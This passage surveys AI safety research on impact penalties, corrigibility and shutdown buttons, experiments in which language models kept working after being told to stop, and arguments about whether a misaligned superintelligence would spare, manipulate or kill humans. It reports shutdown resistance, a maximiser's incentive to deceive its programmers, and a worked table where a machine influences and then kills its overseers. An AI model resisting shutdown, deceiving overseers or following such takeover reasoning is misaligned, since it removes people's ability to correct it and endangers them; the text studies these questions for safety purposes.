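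A penalty on changes to the world itself can protect the soil if it gives soil enough weight. Naiff and Goel describe a machine whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth, which over a billion years shifts the orbits of the planets. If the penalty depends on how much mass moves, killing everyone adds very little to it by comparison. The designers therefore have to specify some of what matters. For survival, the list might be fairly short, with air, water, harvests and temperature near the top. It would be much easier to write than a full account of human values.

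If such a penalty worked, the machine would have reason to leave people in control of their land and supplies, not just to grant them an allotment. But it would also have reason to leave their present problems unsolved. Lindner and colleagues imagine a machine that discovers how to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost while doing its ordinary work. An impact penalty would discourage it from doing so.

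## An optimiser that accepts correction and shutdown

Designers have to choose an impact penalty before the machine starts, when they know least about what it will do. If they could count on the machine to accept correction, a mistake in its goal or penalty would matter less, because people could stop the machine if they saw it draining a river, for example.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out what this would require. They call an agent corrigible if it meets at least four conditions:

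1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the damage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, so any new agent it builds must be corrigible too.

Most of the paper's analysis concerns a single shutdown button. When someone presses it, the agent and any machines it has built should stop. The agent should not try to prevent or cause the press, and it should carry on with its normal task until someone presses the button.

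### Why a maximiser interferes with its button

A paperclip maximiser loses paperclips when it shuts down, so the obvious remedy is to give it points for shutting down when someone presses a button, but it is difficult to choose how many. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button, that running normally is worth 10 points, and that shutting down after a press is worth *c*. If the machine does not interfere, it expects 5 + *c*/2 points. If it gives up one point's worth of paperclips to deceive the programmers into never pressing the button, it gets 9. It therefore does better by deceiving them whenever *c* is below 8.

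If *c* is above 10, the machine does better by getting itself shut down. Soares and colleagues point out that a machine that can't reach its shutdown button might then do harm on purpose to make the programmers press it.

The machine leaves the button alone when *c* is between 8 and 10, but this safe range shrinks as deception becomes easier. If deceiving the programmers lost the machine only a hundredth of a point, *c* would have to lie between 9.98 and 10. The right value also changes as the machine works. If it finds a new supply of wire and running becomes worth 20, an award of 10 is far too low.

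Soares and colleagues also reject penalties for deception. The machine would still gain by misleading its programmers, so it would search for ways to do so that the definition of deception didn't cover. They compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, so that it competes with the heating coil.

### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong proposed a correction that adjusts itself. Let U_N be the score for the normal task and U_S a score that rewards shutting down. After a press, the machine receives U_S plus a correction

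*f* = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press]

which depends on what the machine has done so far. Its expected score is then the same whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that such a machine shuts down after a press, and that it would not give up even one paperclip to change the chance of a press.

However, the optimiser also would not give up a paperclip to keep the shutdown button effective. In one of the paper's examples, it writes software for the heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machinery respond to the shutdown signal takes any extra effort, the optimiser leaves that function out. An optimiser that had built a thousand automatic pumps might stop on command while the pumps went on draining the river.

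The correction also creates an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose a coin toss will give the machine 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. If the machine only watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press would be 10. The correction makes a press worth the same amount, so the machine expects 10 points with the arm and builds it.

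*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) reviews a later version by Jessica Taylor called causal indifference. The agent prepares for both possible instructions as if it could not influence which one arrives. It therefore has a reason to make sure the pumps can stop, but still has no reason to give people the information they need to decide well.

### Preferences only between runs of equal length

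The safe range for *c* is narrow because an ordinary agent can rank any two outcomes. If it is indifferent between a short run and a long one, a single extra paperclip in the long run would make it prefer the long run. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is one possible run of the agent from start to shutdown. Such agents would not rank a shorter trajectory against a longer one.

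Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X, and has no preference if it picks between them at random. A paperclip-making POST-agent choosing between two one-year runs always picks the one with more paperclips. It picks at random between a one-year run and a ten-year run, however many more paperclips the longer run would produce.

Real plans rarely fix how long an agent will run. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a rule he calls Neutrality+. Roughly, the agent adds up a plan's expected scores for each possible running time, ignoring how likely each running time is. It behaves as if it were certain it could not affect when it shuts down.

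Here is how the rule applies to a machine that will run for either one year or ten:

| Plan | Score if it runs one year | Score if it runs ten years | Chance of shutdown after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 | 50 | 90% |
| Block the button | 4 | 49 | 1% |
| Leave the button alone, strip the farmland | 20 | 300 | 90% |

Given only the first two plans, an ordinary maximiser blocks the shutdown button because doing so raises its expected score from 9.5 to about 48.6. A POST-agent leaves the button alone because that plan scores 5 + 50 = 55, while blocking it scores 4 + 49 = 53. But the third plan scores 320, so the POST-agent chooses it and strips the farmland.

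That isn't an objection to Thornley's proof. He uses an agent that cares only about paperclips to show that POST should work almost regardless of what the agent wants, and he offers POST as a third line of defence in case developers fail to give agents good goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. It does mean, however, that POST protects only the shutdown switch. The agent wouldn't strip the farmland to avoid shutdown, but if stripping it happened to leave nobody alive to press the button, the plan would still score 320, and the rule would give the agent no reason to hold back.

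In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested a way of training this behaviour. Their agents collected coins on small grids, each with a button that delayed shutdown by a few steps. An agent played the same grid 32 times, and its reward fell if it kept choosing the same running time. It couldn't remember its earlier attempts, so the best it could do was choose at random.

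On grids they had not seen in training, agents trained with two standard methods scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, where 1 means choosing each running time equally often. Compared with agents trained normally, they also collected 11% and 18% more of the coins available in their chosen time. A language model that chose from written options scored 0.96 for neutrality and collected everything available. These early results on grids and multiple-choice questions are weak evidence about a superintelligence, but they show that this odd pattern of preferences can carry over to new situations.

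In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad objects that the measure of usefulness counts only the coins available in the chosen time. Even if pressing the delay button would bring in a thousand coins instead of one, a neutral agent presses it only half the time, so there is no limit to how much it can lose. He compares its reasoning to that of a tax dodger who argues that he will be richer for not having paid, whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely.

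He also doubts that developers need to make this sacrifice, since a catastrophe requires an agent that carries on after people have told it emphatically that it is about to cause one. A theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. Thorstad's objection is similar to the one he made to counting rearranged goals. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered an albino snake. Neither objection rules out a catastrophe caused by an indifferent optimiser, which would understand the warning but have no reason to act on it.

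### Five goals in order of priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps the maximiser but changes its objective. The paper starts from an impossibility result about environments with three features. The agent can switch itself off, after which its reward is zero for ever. It can also rewrite its reward to a constant more than twice as high as any genuine reward. Finally, the reward function scores some catastrophic states slightly above zero, even though people hate them.

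Nayebi proves that no single reward can make a maximiser meet all the shutdown conditions in every environment. A maximiser that expects any positive reward from continuing won't switch off. It will rewrite its reward if it can, and it will cause a catastrophe if that is the only way to get a large reward.

The proposed alternative scores the agent on five goals and gives each a weight. The example weights below satisfy Nayebi's conditions, provided any impact the agent has lowers the fourth score by at least 0.5.

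| Goal | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 10 |
| Keeping the switch working | 0 if the chance that the switch works stays the same, down to −1 if it changes | 7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| Low impact | 0 if the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals stays the same, down to −1 | 5 |
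| The task | between −1 and +1 | 1 |

If the agent acts without approval, it loses 2 × 10 = 20 points and can gain at most 19 (12 for truthfulness, 5 for low impact and 2 for the task), so it always waits for approval. If it lies, it loses 12 points and can gain at most 7. If it has any impact, it loses at least 2.5 points, more than the 2 it could add to its task score.

The ranking works because the task score has a limit. Benavoli and colleagues achieve a similar design without a limit by making obedience to a shutdown instruction worth infinitely more than any task score.

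Nayebi's agent avoids the impossibility result because the total it maximises rewards deference directly and the agent has no way to replace that total with a better one. Having five scores is not enough in itself, since the agent still maximises a single total. The second score penalises any change in the chance that the switch works. Taken literally, it would discourage the agent from repairing a broken switch, although Soares and colleagues want the agent to make such repairs.

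The first main theorem covers a one-round off-switch game in which the human and the machine each know things the other doesn't. A machine with suitable weights always waits, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and has as little impact as possible, then does the task as well as those limits allow. This holds even if the human is irrational or knows much less than the machine. The robots in the earlier off-switch games sometimes acted without asking in those cases.

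The second theorem allows for imperfect training and planning. If the combined error is ε, the chance that the agent breaks one of the safety rules is at most a constant times ε. With the weights above, the constant is 3.2, so if the error is 0.01 points, that chance is at most 3.2%.

The third extends the guarantee to many rounds and to any machines the agent builds, as long as they inherit the same five goals, but it is much weaker. If the agent's discount factor is below about 1/3, designers can meet the conditions by adjusting the weights. Otherwise they have to cap the rewards. With a discount factor of 0.3, the bound on failure over ten rounds is about 73,000 times the error term, so the error would have to be minute for the bound to be useful. A separate bound on gradual loss of human control puts the chance of an almost total loss over ten rounds at no more than about 95%. An agent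 that discounts this steeply also gives practically no weight to a harvest that fails twenty rounds later.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, went further in 2024 and proposed making corrigibility the agent's only goal. Any other goal can conflict with correction, but an agent that wanted only to help particular people oversee and correct it would have no other goal to protect from them. If the trained goal were slightly wrong, the agent should still help its overseers find the mistake.

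Even an agent with this goal could use up resources. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might use a lot of them checking and rechecking that it could still shut down, much as Bostrom's machine keeps recounting its million paperclips. An agent of the kind Harms wants would stop checking if its overseers told it to, but they would first have to notice the checking.

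### Whether current models stop when told

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) describe giving thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 still answered later problems in 88–95% of runs.

Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the user's message told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Explaining why the model was being shut down also worked, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace it.

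This looks more like confusion between two instructions than an attempt to survive, though one result fits that reading less well. Benavoli and colleagues report that most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though developers normally intend the system prompt to override other instructions.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, ran a much larger experiment on newer models. They took recordings of AI agents working on software and inserted a request to stop. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections and tested seven models on each, with six versions of the request inserted at ten different points, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from a trusted operator.

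Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on a set of programming problems, 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers and 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks. On the command-line tasks, the researchers also tried requests without a signature check, and requests planted in data that the model read as it worked. A model should ignore the planted requests.

| Model | Didn't stop, signature check available | Didn't stop, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
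|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Obeying every request to stop is dangerous too. If a machine that did this ran a country's irrigation, anyone who could plant a forged message in its data could dry out the fields. Signatures on requests help a great deal, at least for most of these models.

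In the sessions with real developers, 60.8% of the failures to stop came after the model had confirmed the request's signature. In about a quarter of the failures in these sessions, the model gave an explanation that put the task first. When Kimi K3 was told to stop because it had nearly used up its budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, it replied that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. In 18.5% of the failures, the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing, and these failures seem harmless.

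A model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour. But Omohundro expected unfinished work to make a machine avoid shutdown, and here it sometimes outweighed a genuine order to stop. The stakes were tiny, and because the researchers always supplied the order, such tests can't show whether people would have known they needed to give one.

### What people must notice for themselves

Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to humans are logically independent. Suppose an action is worth −2 to people and shutting down is worth −1. A fully corrigible machine proposes the action truthfully and waits for an answer. If its overseer approves everything, people get −2 every time, although the machine has broken no rule. Conversely, a machine that disabled its off switch and then did something useful would benefit people without being corrigible.

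Carey and Everitt add two conditions to obedience to ensure that it benefits the human, and Nayebi adopts both. Vigilance means that the human asks for shutdown whenever letting the machine continue has a lower expected value than stopping it. Caution means that shutting the machine down must not leave people worse off than some neutral level. Without caution, a machine could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, for instance by becoming the only thing that could run the water system. If the machine is obedient and cautious and the human is vigilant, the expected result for the human is never negative.

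A hypothetical region grows its food with water from an aquifer that holds 1,000 units and gains 10 a year from rain. An obedient machine whose task is to raise the harvest pumps out 60 a year, which will empty the aquifer in 20 years. Nobody measures the water level. Each year the machine submits a plan, waits for approval, and truthfully reports that the harvest has grown. It never tampers with its off switch. In the twentieth year the wells fail and someone shuts the machine down. It stops at once, but the region now depends on 60 units of water a year and rain supplies only 10.

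If someone had measured the water after five years, pressing the button would have saved 750 units but could not have brought back what was already gone. Nayebi recognises that a truthful message can leave out something crucial, and relies on the low-impact goal to deal with such cases. But the falling water affects that goal only if one of the auxiliary goals depends on the water, so the designers would again need to know that the water mattered.

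The overseers in this story might count as vigilant, because Carey and Everitt define vigilance by the information people have. Suppose machines like this one run ten regions that look alike to their overseers. Nine regions gain 1 each, and the tenth, which has the small aquifer, loses 5. The average gain is (9 − 5)/10 = 0.4, so vigilant overseers would let all ten machines continue. The theorem's guarantee would hold even though the tenth region would run out of water.

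Carey and Everitt suggest training agents to explain the consequences of their plans, and having AI advisers debate those plans. Either might reveal the threat to the aquifer. They admit that ensuring vigilance every time is a strict requirement, and that constant supervision may be impractical. Supervising a superintelligence would be harder still, because it could propose more plans in a day than people could read in a lifetime.

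In other cases the overseers know what harm the machine will do. Suppose the owners of the pumps have measured the water and want to sell it, although this will leave villages on the same aquifer with none. They order the machine to pump faster. It tells them truthfully what will happen to the villages, they confirm the order, and it pumps. The machine is corrigible throughout, and the owners count as vigilant because the model includes only the overseer's own utility.

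*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, however malicious. According to the paper, designing agents that are corrigible but also refuse misuse is an unsolved problem. Such an agent would protect the villages from a thief who took over the machine, but not from owners with a legal right to the water.

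The machine could refuse to pump and still meet the conditions set by Soares and colleagues, which require it to accept changes and shutdown but not to carry out every task. But the owners could then change it so that it no longer refused, and a corrigible machine would let them. Carey and Everitt conclude that designers have to limit users' control where requests would do harm. They think control through a democratic process may be better, though a majority can also make harmful requests.

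The leading AI companies combine obedience with limits of this kind. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, tells them to follow instructions from developers and users within boundaries that OpenAI sets. Anthropic's published guidance for its Claude models tells them not to undermine human oversight. A company's boundaries could stop a customer from ordering the pumping, but they would not stop the company itself, which can change them whenever it likes.

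## An optimiser that spares humans because it is cheap

Suppose all the designs above partly fail, and developers end up with a superintelligence that nobody can stop and that cares about people only slightly. Some researchers think people could survive even then, because keeping them alive would take very little of the machine's resources.

### The cost of keeping people alive

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts. That is about five millionths of the sunlight reaching Earth, and about two parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's total output.

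These 800 gigawatts are only the energy in people's food. If crops turn 1% of the sunlight they receive into food, growing it takes 80,000 gigawatts of sunlight, about a two-thousandth of what reaches the planet.

People also need a planet they can live on, which is harder to provide. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the difficulties in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another supplement to their book. A machine that surrounded the Sun with solar panels would have to leave a gap for the Earth. Panels closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does, so keeping the gap in the right place would take effort. The panels would also give off infrared radiation, which would overheat the Earth unless the machine aimed it elsewhere.

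Industry on the Earth would produce heat too. A planet's absolute temperature rises roughly with the fourth root of the heat it radiates. If factories and computers gave off a tenth as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, the surface would warm by about 7°C. A hundredth as much would warm it by about 0.7°C, and would still be 1,500 times the energy in everyone's food. To let people live outdoors, a machine would therefore have to restrict its industry on the Earth or move it into space, and either would take time.

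Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks this delay is the main way sparing humans would set the machine back. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably slow the machine's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The delay matters because the universe is expanding, which carries galaxies out of reach for ever. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year, so a month's delay would lose the machine about one part in 60 billion.

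That is a tiny share of an enormous amount. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a LessWrong post, estimates that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach about 4 billion galaxies. At 100 billion stars per galaxy, a month's delay in setting out loses nearly 7 billion stars, almost one for every person alive. Letting people keep the Sun would mean giving up one star, which is trivial by comparison.

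A machine could also save people without saving much else. Greenblatt thinks that preserving the Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of the machine's resources, and that housing people in shelters while it boiled the oceans would take even less. Scanning their brains and running them as software might take only about a trillionth. If the machine cared just enough to choose the option that used the fewest resources, it might scan people in this way, which many of them would regard as death.

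### Where slight concern might come from

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made a similar case before Greenblatt. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and they devote far more than a millionth of their resources to the interests of weaker creatures. A machine trained on human writing might keep at least a little of this habit. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares this to how people would treat a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which they probably wouldn't let die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources.

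A machine that doesn't care about people might still spare them if someone else gave it something in return. Greenblatt suggests that it could meet aliens who care about humans. It might also engage in "acausal trade", in which agents that cannot communicate each do what the other wants because they predict that the other will do the same. A commenter on his post doubts that such trading partners exist, because they would have to be sad about the loss of humans in particular and not accept a trillion other happy beings instead. The machine could also store digital copies of people for a future trade and let the originals die.

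Yudkowsky and Soares reply, as in the comparison with Arnault's $77, that we shouldn't expect the machine to spare humans just because doing so would take few of its resources. In their view, a machine would devote 800 gigawatts to people only if it cared about the result more than about anything else it could do with that power. Yudkowsky adds that even if Arnault gave away his fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out before making three billion gifts. There are far more than three billion possible uses for $77, so he would be unlikely to pay for any particular one.

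Some kinds of concern for humans wouldn't help them either. The commenter on Greenblatt's post imagines a machine whose training left it with a crude version of a goal about people. It might fill space with simplified simulated humans who constantly praise its work, and have no use for real humans.

### Sums, constraints and diminishing returns

Whether slight concern is enough depends on how it enters the machine's goal. In a **weighted sum**, the machine adds the value of human lives to the value of everything else. The same commenter describes a machine that scores 1,000 points for each star it uses and 10 for each star it gives to people, and loses 1 point for each person it kills. Killing all 8 billion people would lose it as many points as it would gain from using 8 million stars. The commenter supposes this machine would slow down to keep people alive, but would never give them a star.

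By the figures above, however, the optimiser would lose 8 million stars in less than an hour of delay. It would wait a month only if it valued each person at about 0.8 of a star, or 800 points. Having more resources would not make it more generous, because in a universe with twice as many galaxies it would lose twice as many stars to the same delay. An agent can therefore care about people and still kill them, as in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's third theorem.

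By contrast, a machine under a **constraint** never to cause a human death would wait as long as necessary, however many stars it lost. Its designers or its training might instead limit how much it will give up for people. A limit of one billionth of its resources would allow a delay of five years, but one trillionth would allow less than two days. Greenblatt's argument therefore works for some very small limits but not for others.

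With **diminishing returns**, each extra star is worth less than the one before. Suppose every doubling of its resources adds one point to the machine's score. A month's delay then loses it only about 0.00000000002 points, so it would accept the delay if human survival added even a billionth of a point. This holds however large the universe is. But the machine might also have diminishing returns on the number of people. If every tenfold increase in that number were worth the same to it, 8,000 survivors would provide almost 40% of the value of 8 billion, and it might save only those few.

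Nobody knows which kind of goal training would produce. Yudkowsky expects a messy one with many parts, at least one of which could always do slightly better with more energy. In a weighted sum, that part would outweigh all those satisfied with less. He also argues that a company whose AI settled for one solar panel would call it a failure and build a more ambitious one. That wouldn't rule out a goal with diminishing returns, because a machine that gained a point each time its resources doubled would still try to take nearly everything. People, at least, often treat the lives of others as a constraint. Thorstad, for instance, would presumably refuse to rob a bank however much money it held.

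Impatience can remove every reason for the machine to spare humans except an absolute constraint. If it values everything 1% less for each year of waiting, a month's delay reduces the value of what it can achieve by about one part in 1,200. This is 50 million times the loss from the expansion of the universe over that month.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs seized practically all power, about half of all living people would die on average, and humanity would have about a 25% chance of extinction. He calls the notes containing these estimates speculative and low-effort.

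| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, extinction included |
| A wish to kill people or change them drastically | 4% | 8% chance that many die |
| The takeover itself | 5% | about 25% of people die on average |

For industrial expansion, he starts with an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, whether from their own concern or from trade. He then allows a 20% chance that this motive is not enough. The AIs might be impatient, or they might be racing each other and unable to agree to slow down. They might also never get round to protecting people, just as people and organisations rarely attend to things that take few resources but matter to them only very slightly.

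Multiplying 85% by 80% gives a 68% chance that the AIs have slight motives to spare humans and that these motives are enough. Greenblatt raises this to about 75%, partly because the AIs might care a good deal and partly because they might not want to expand quickly. His estimate of total deaths combines the remaining 25% chance of extinction with the deaths he expects in the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people.

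The 68% depends mostly on the first number, 85%, which is a guess. The commenter would put the chance that AIs care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Replacing 85% with 15% lowers the 68% to 12%. The figures also depend on what counts as death. Greenblatt counts brain scans as deaths only if people would reject them on reflection.

Even his optimistic cases leave people without power. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes how they might live. A mature superintelligence would have no use for human work, so it would have no reason to mistreat people the way farmers mistreat animals for profit. It could give them excellent lives within a small allotment of matter and energy. But they could never get more, so they could never become as capable as the machines in charge.

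A commenter on that post finds the balance fragile, because people would die out if the machine valued them slightly less and would get a real share of power if it valued them slightly more. The allotment is most at risk early on, when the machine has only the Earth to build with and people need the same land.

### People as a threat

A machine may have a reason to kill people that has nothing to do with energy. Like Omohundro's chess robot, almost any machine that is sure of its goal can expect to do worse if humans might override it. According to *The Veto Variable*, it could respond by complying, making itself indispensable, influencing the people in charge or removing them. Its choice depends on what it would gain and lose from each.

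Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and there is a 10% chance that people will stop the machine before it achieves anything, so its expected score is 90 points.

| Response | Early on, when people run its power stations | Later, when robots run them |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 90 | 90 |
| Influence the overseers, cutting the chance to 2% at a cost of 1 point | 97 | 97 |
| Kill the overseers, losing whatever depends on them | 70 | 99.9 |

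The machine does best by influencing its overseers until robots can do their work, and then by killing the overseers. This reasoning does not apply to a machine that is unsure of its goal or expects people to catch its mistakes, because an override might help it.

If the machine later becomes too strong for anyone to stop, the off switch no longer gives it a reason to kill anyone. But people could still be dangerous by building a rival, as Soares suggests. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that they build one that takes half of everything. The expected loss is one part in two million, which is 30,000 times the loss from a month's delay. So even a machine willing to spare the energy for people might not accept the risk of leaving them alone.

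The optimiser could also deal with the risk without killing anyone, for example by taking away all advanced computers and watching for attempts to build more. An optimiser that cared slightly about people would prefer this method if it worked well enough, and people would then survive under guard.

The danger is probably greatest while an AI is strong enough to attack but not sure of winning. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill more people for this reason, and he notes that failed takeover attempts could also kill many. But an AI that still needed human allies might do better by killing fewer.

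A machine strongly concerned with human welfare would lose most of its motive for killing people, but not its motive for taking control. According to *The Veto Variable*, a machine whose goal required people to flourish would defeat that goal by wiping them out. It could still manipulate or replace the few people who could switch it off, unless its idea of human welfare included self-government.

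### Trade with a much stronger machine

A superintelligence might spare people because it gains from keeping them, even if it doesn't care about them. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) works through four models of a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants the zinc humans produce so it can make paperclips. Thompson assumes the machine can control any agents it builds, whereas Gans expected a paperclip maker to restrain itself for fear of its own successors.

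In the first model, people can still punish theft, and they will if doing so leaves them better off than letting the machine keep the zinc. The machine foresees this and buys the zinc instead of stealing it. People stay in control of what they own. This is the only one of the four models in which the machine is subject to human government.

In the second case, the machine is too strong to punish, but people can move to territory that a rival machine controls. If the local machine takes everything, they leave, so it may take only part of what they produce. In the third case, people have nowhere to go. The machine may still restrain itself, because people who lose everything have no reason to keep producing. Thompson compares this machine to a dictator who taxes a country instead of looting it.

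The same condition decides the second and third models. Let *S* be what the machine gets from taking everything in the first year, *s* what it gets in each later year after doing so, *T* what it gets each year from a tax, and δ how much it values next year's zinc relative to this year's. It prefers the tax if

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

With *S* = 100, *s* = 20 and *T* = 60, the machine chooses the tax if δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and warns that training machines to care only about the short term could backfire by making them loot.

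In the fourth model, the machine has only one chance to take anything. People protect themselves by producing only what they need to live, and offer to make more if the machine pays first. If trade is worth 10 to the machine and ignoring people is worth 8, it pays in advance as long as waiting for delivery reduces the value of the trade by no more than a fifth. Otherwise it ignores them and they live at subsistence level.

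Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the machine, they cannot leave, and the machine is impatient. The mathematics is sound, but the models leave out the possibility that the machine has a better use for the land. For example, it could also clear people away, get nothing in the first year while it built its own mines, and then get 100 a year.

| δ | Tax people | Take everything | Replace people |
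|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86 | 109 | 43 |
| 0.55 | 133 | 124 | 122 |
| 0.9 | 600 | 280 | 900 |

The numbers are total values over an unlimited future. The machine now taxes people only if δ is between 0.5 and 0.6. Above 0.6, more patience is worse for people, because the machine is willing to wait for the mines. Thompson argues in partial reply that the machine's own computing power would have better uses than mundane work. That is a reason to let people do the work, but not to let them have the land. The machine could also build simpler robots for mundane tasks.

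While it lasted, this arrangement would keep productive people alive and perhaps healthy. Thompson accepts that the machine might enslave them, but expects a patient owner to provide food, medical care and education if these raised output. By the same logic, the machine would have no reason to feed people who are too old or ill to work.

Thompson also considers a machine that needs nothing from humans but harms them by accident, for example through pollution. He suggests that people might pay it to stop, and would try harder to find a way to pay if the harm were greater. But they cannot pay if they have nothing the machine wants. The fourth model has a similar gap, since a machine that ignored people while it enclosed the Sun would freeze them.

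### Property and law

If people can't offer the machine enough to make trade worthwhile, they might still hope that the law would protect what they own. In *A Case for AI Safety via Law*, Johnston (2023) argues that AI systems should obey the same laws as humans, and that effective legal systems are the best way to make them safe. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote in 2009 that sharing an acceptable law matters more in the long run than agreeing on values. Relying on law would have the great advantage that nobody would have to describe everything humans care about.

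Johnston requires that agents have effective motives to comply, such as education, social pressure or coercion. Coercion works while human governments are strong enough to use it, as in Thompson's first model. After that, the law protects people only if the machine's designers have made it value obeying the law, or if other machines enforce it.

Other machines might have good reason to let people keep their property. If many machines were about equally strong, they would need some way to settle disputes without fighting. Suppose a shared system of property saves each of them 5% of its wealth, and people own 1% of everything. If robbing people would wreck the system, the machines would lose more than they gained. People would then keep their land and decide how to use it, even though they could not defend it.

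But the machines might be able to rob people without undermining their own property rights, by agreeing that the rules apply only to machines. European settlers in North America used courts and property law among themselves while they took land from Native Americans. Yudkowsky also cites this history against the hope that trade will protect people.

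## Whether a design can be proved to keep humans alive

Nobody may be able to repair a powerful machine once it is running, so it would help a great deal to prove beforehand that its design keeps people alive. Researchers attempt this in at least three ways. Some place the design in a small, fully described world and work out what its best plan does to the humans there. Others prove that a system that starts in an acceptable state never reaches an unacceptable one. Others prove that the software itself does what its designers intended.

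### Small worlds

The Bit Universe allows a check of the first kind. Its two regions of four symbols each have only 3⁸ = 6,561 possible arrangements, so a computer could check them all and find exactly when the agent burns the human region. Such a check is most informative when a design fails it, because if an agent strips the human region in a world this simple, designers have no reason to expect it to behave better where it has more to gain. The railway junction that Cross and colleagues describe, which has four outcomes, is also small enough to check completely.

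Passing shows much less, because a small world leaves out most of the ways to do harm. Adding them soon produces too many arrangements to check every one. A Bit Universe with 100 symbols, for example, has about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

Marks (2024), in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, argues that nobody can prove, by inspecting the design, that the agents a language model simulates want what people want. The argument uses the "Löbian obstacle", which comes from a theorem in logic: a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Marks proposes running simplified simulations, with less detail, fewer parts or a shorter lifetime, and extrapolating from the results. The extrapolation is the weak point, since an agent may leave people's resources alone in a small simulation only because it cannot yet use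 them.

### A forest that must not run out

The second kind of check can cover an unlimited number of steps without trying each one. Let *R* be the stock of something people need, such as wood in a forest that supplies all their fuel. Each year the forest grows by *g*, people use *h*, and an AI system takes *u*:

*R*(next year) = *R* + *g* − *h* − *u*

People survive as long as the stock never falls below a floor, *F*. Next year's stock will be at least *F* if

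*u* ≤ *R* + *g* − *h* − *F*

If the stock starts at or above the floor and the machine obeys this rule every year, the stock never falls below the floor, because each year ends in a state where the same argument applies. Mathematicians call a set of states invariant if a system that starts in the set never leaves it. When the stock is at the floor, the machine can obey the rule only if *g* is at least *h*, because it cannot take less than nothing. If people alone use more wood than grows back, restricting the machine cannot save them.

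If a forest holds 1,000 units of wood and grows by 50 a year, people use 30 a year, and the floor is 200, the rule lets the machine take 1,000 + 50 − 30 − 200 = 820 in the first year. An optimiser with any use for wood takes all 820, which leaves the stock at 200, and then takes 20 a year for ever. The proof is sound and people survive on their 30 a year, but the machine has used most of their forest and left them no reserve.

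Engineers can make the machine approach the floor more slowly with a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive inside the acceptable set and zero at its edge. Here *R* − *F* will do. If the machine has to leave at least 90% of that margin each year, the rule becomes

*u* ≤ *g* − *h* + 0.1 × (*R* − *F*)

and the machine can take only 100 in the first year. The guarantee is the same, but people have more time to discover a mistake in the numbers.

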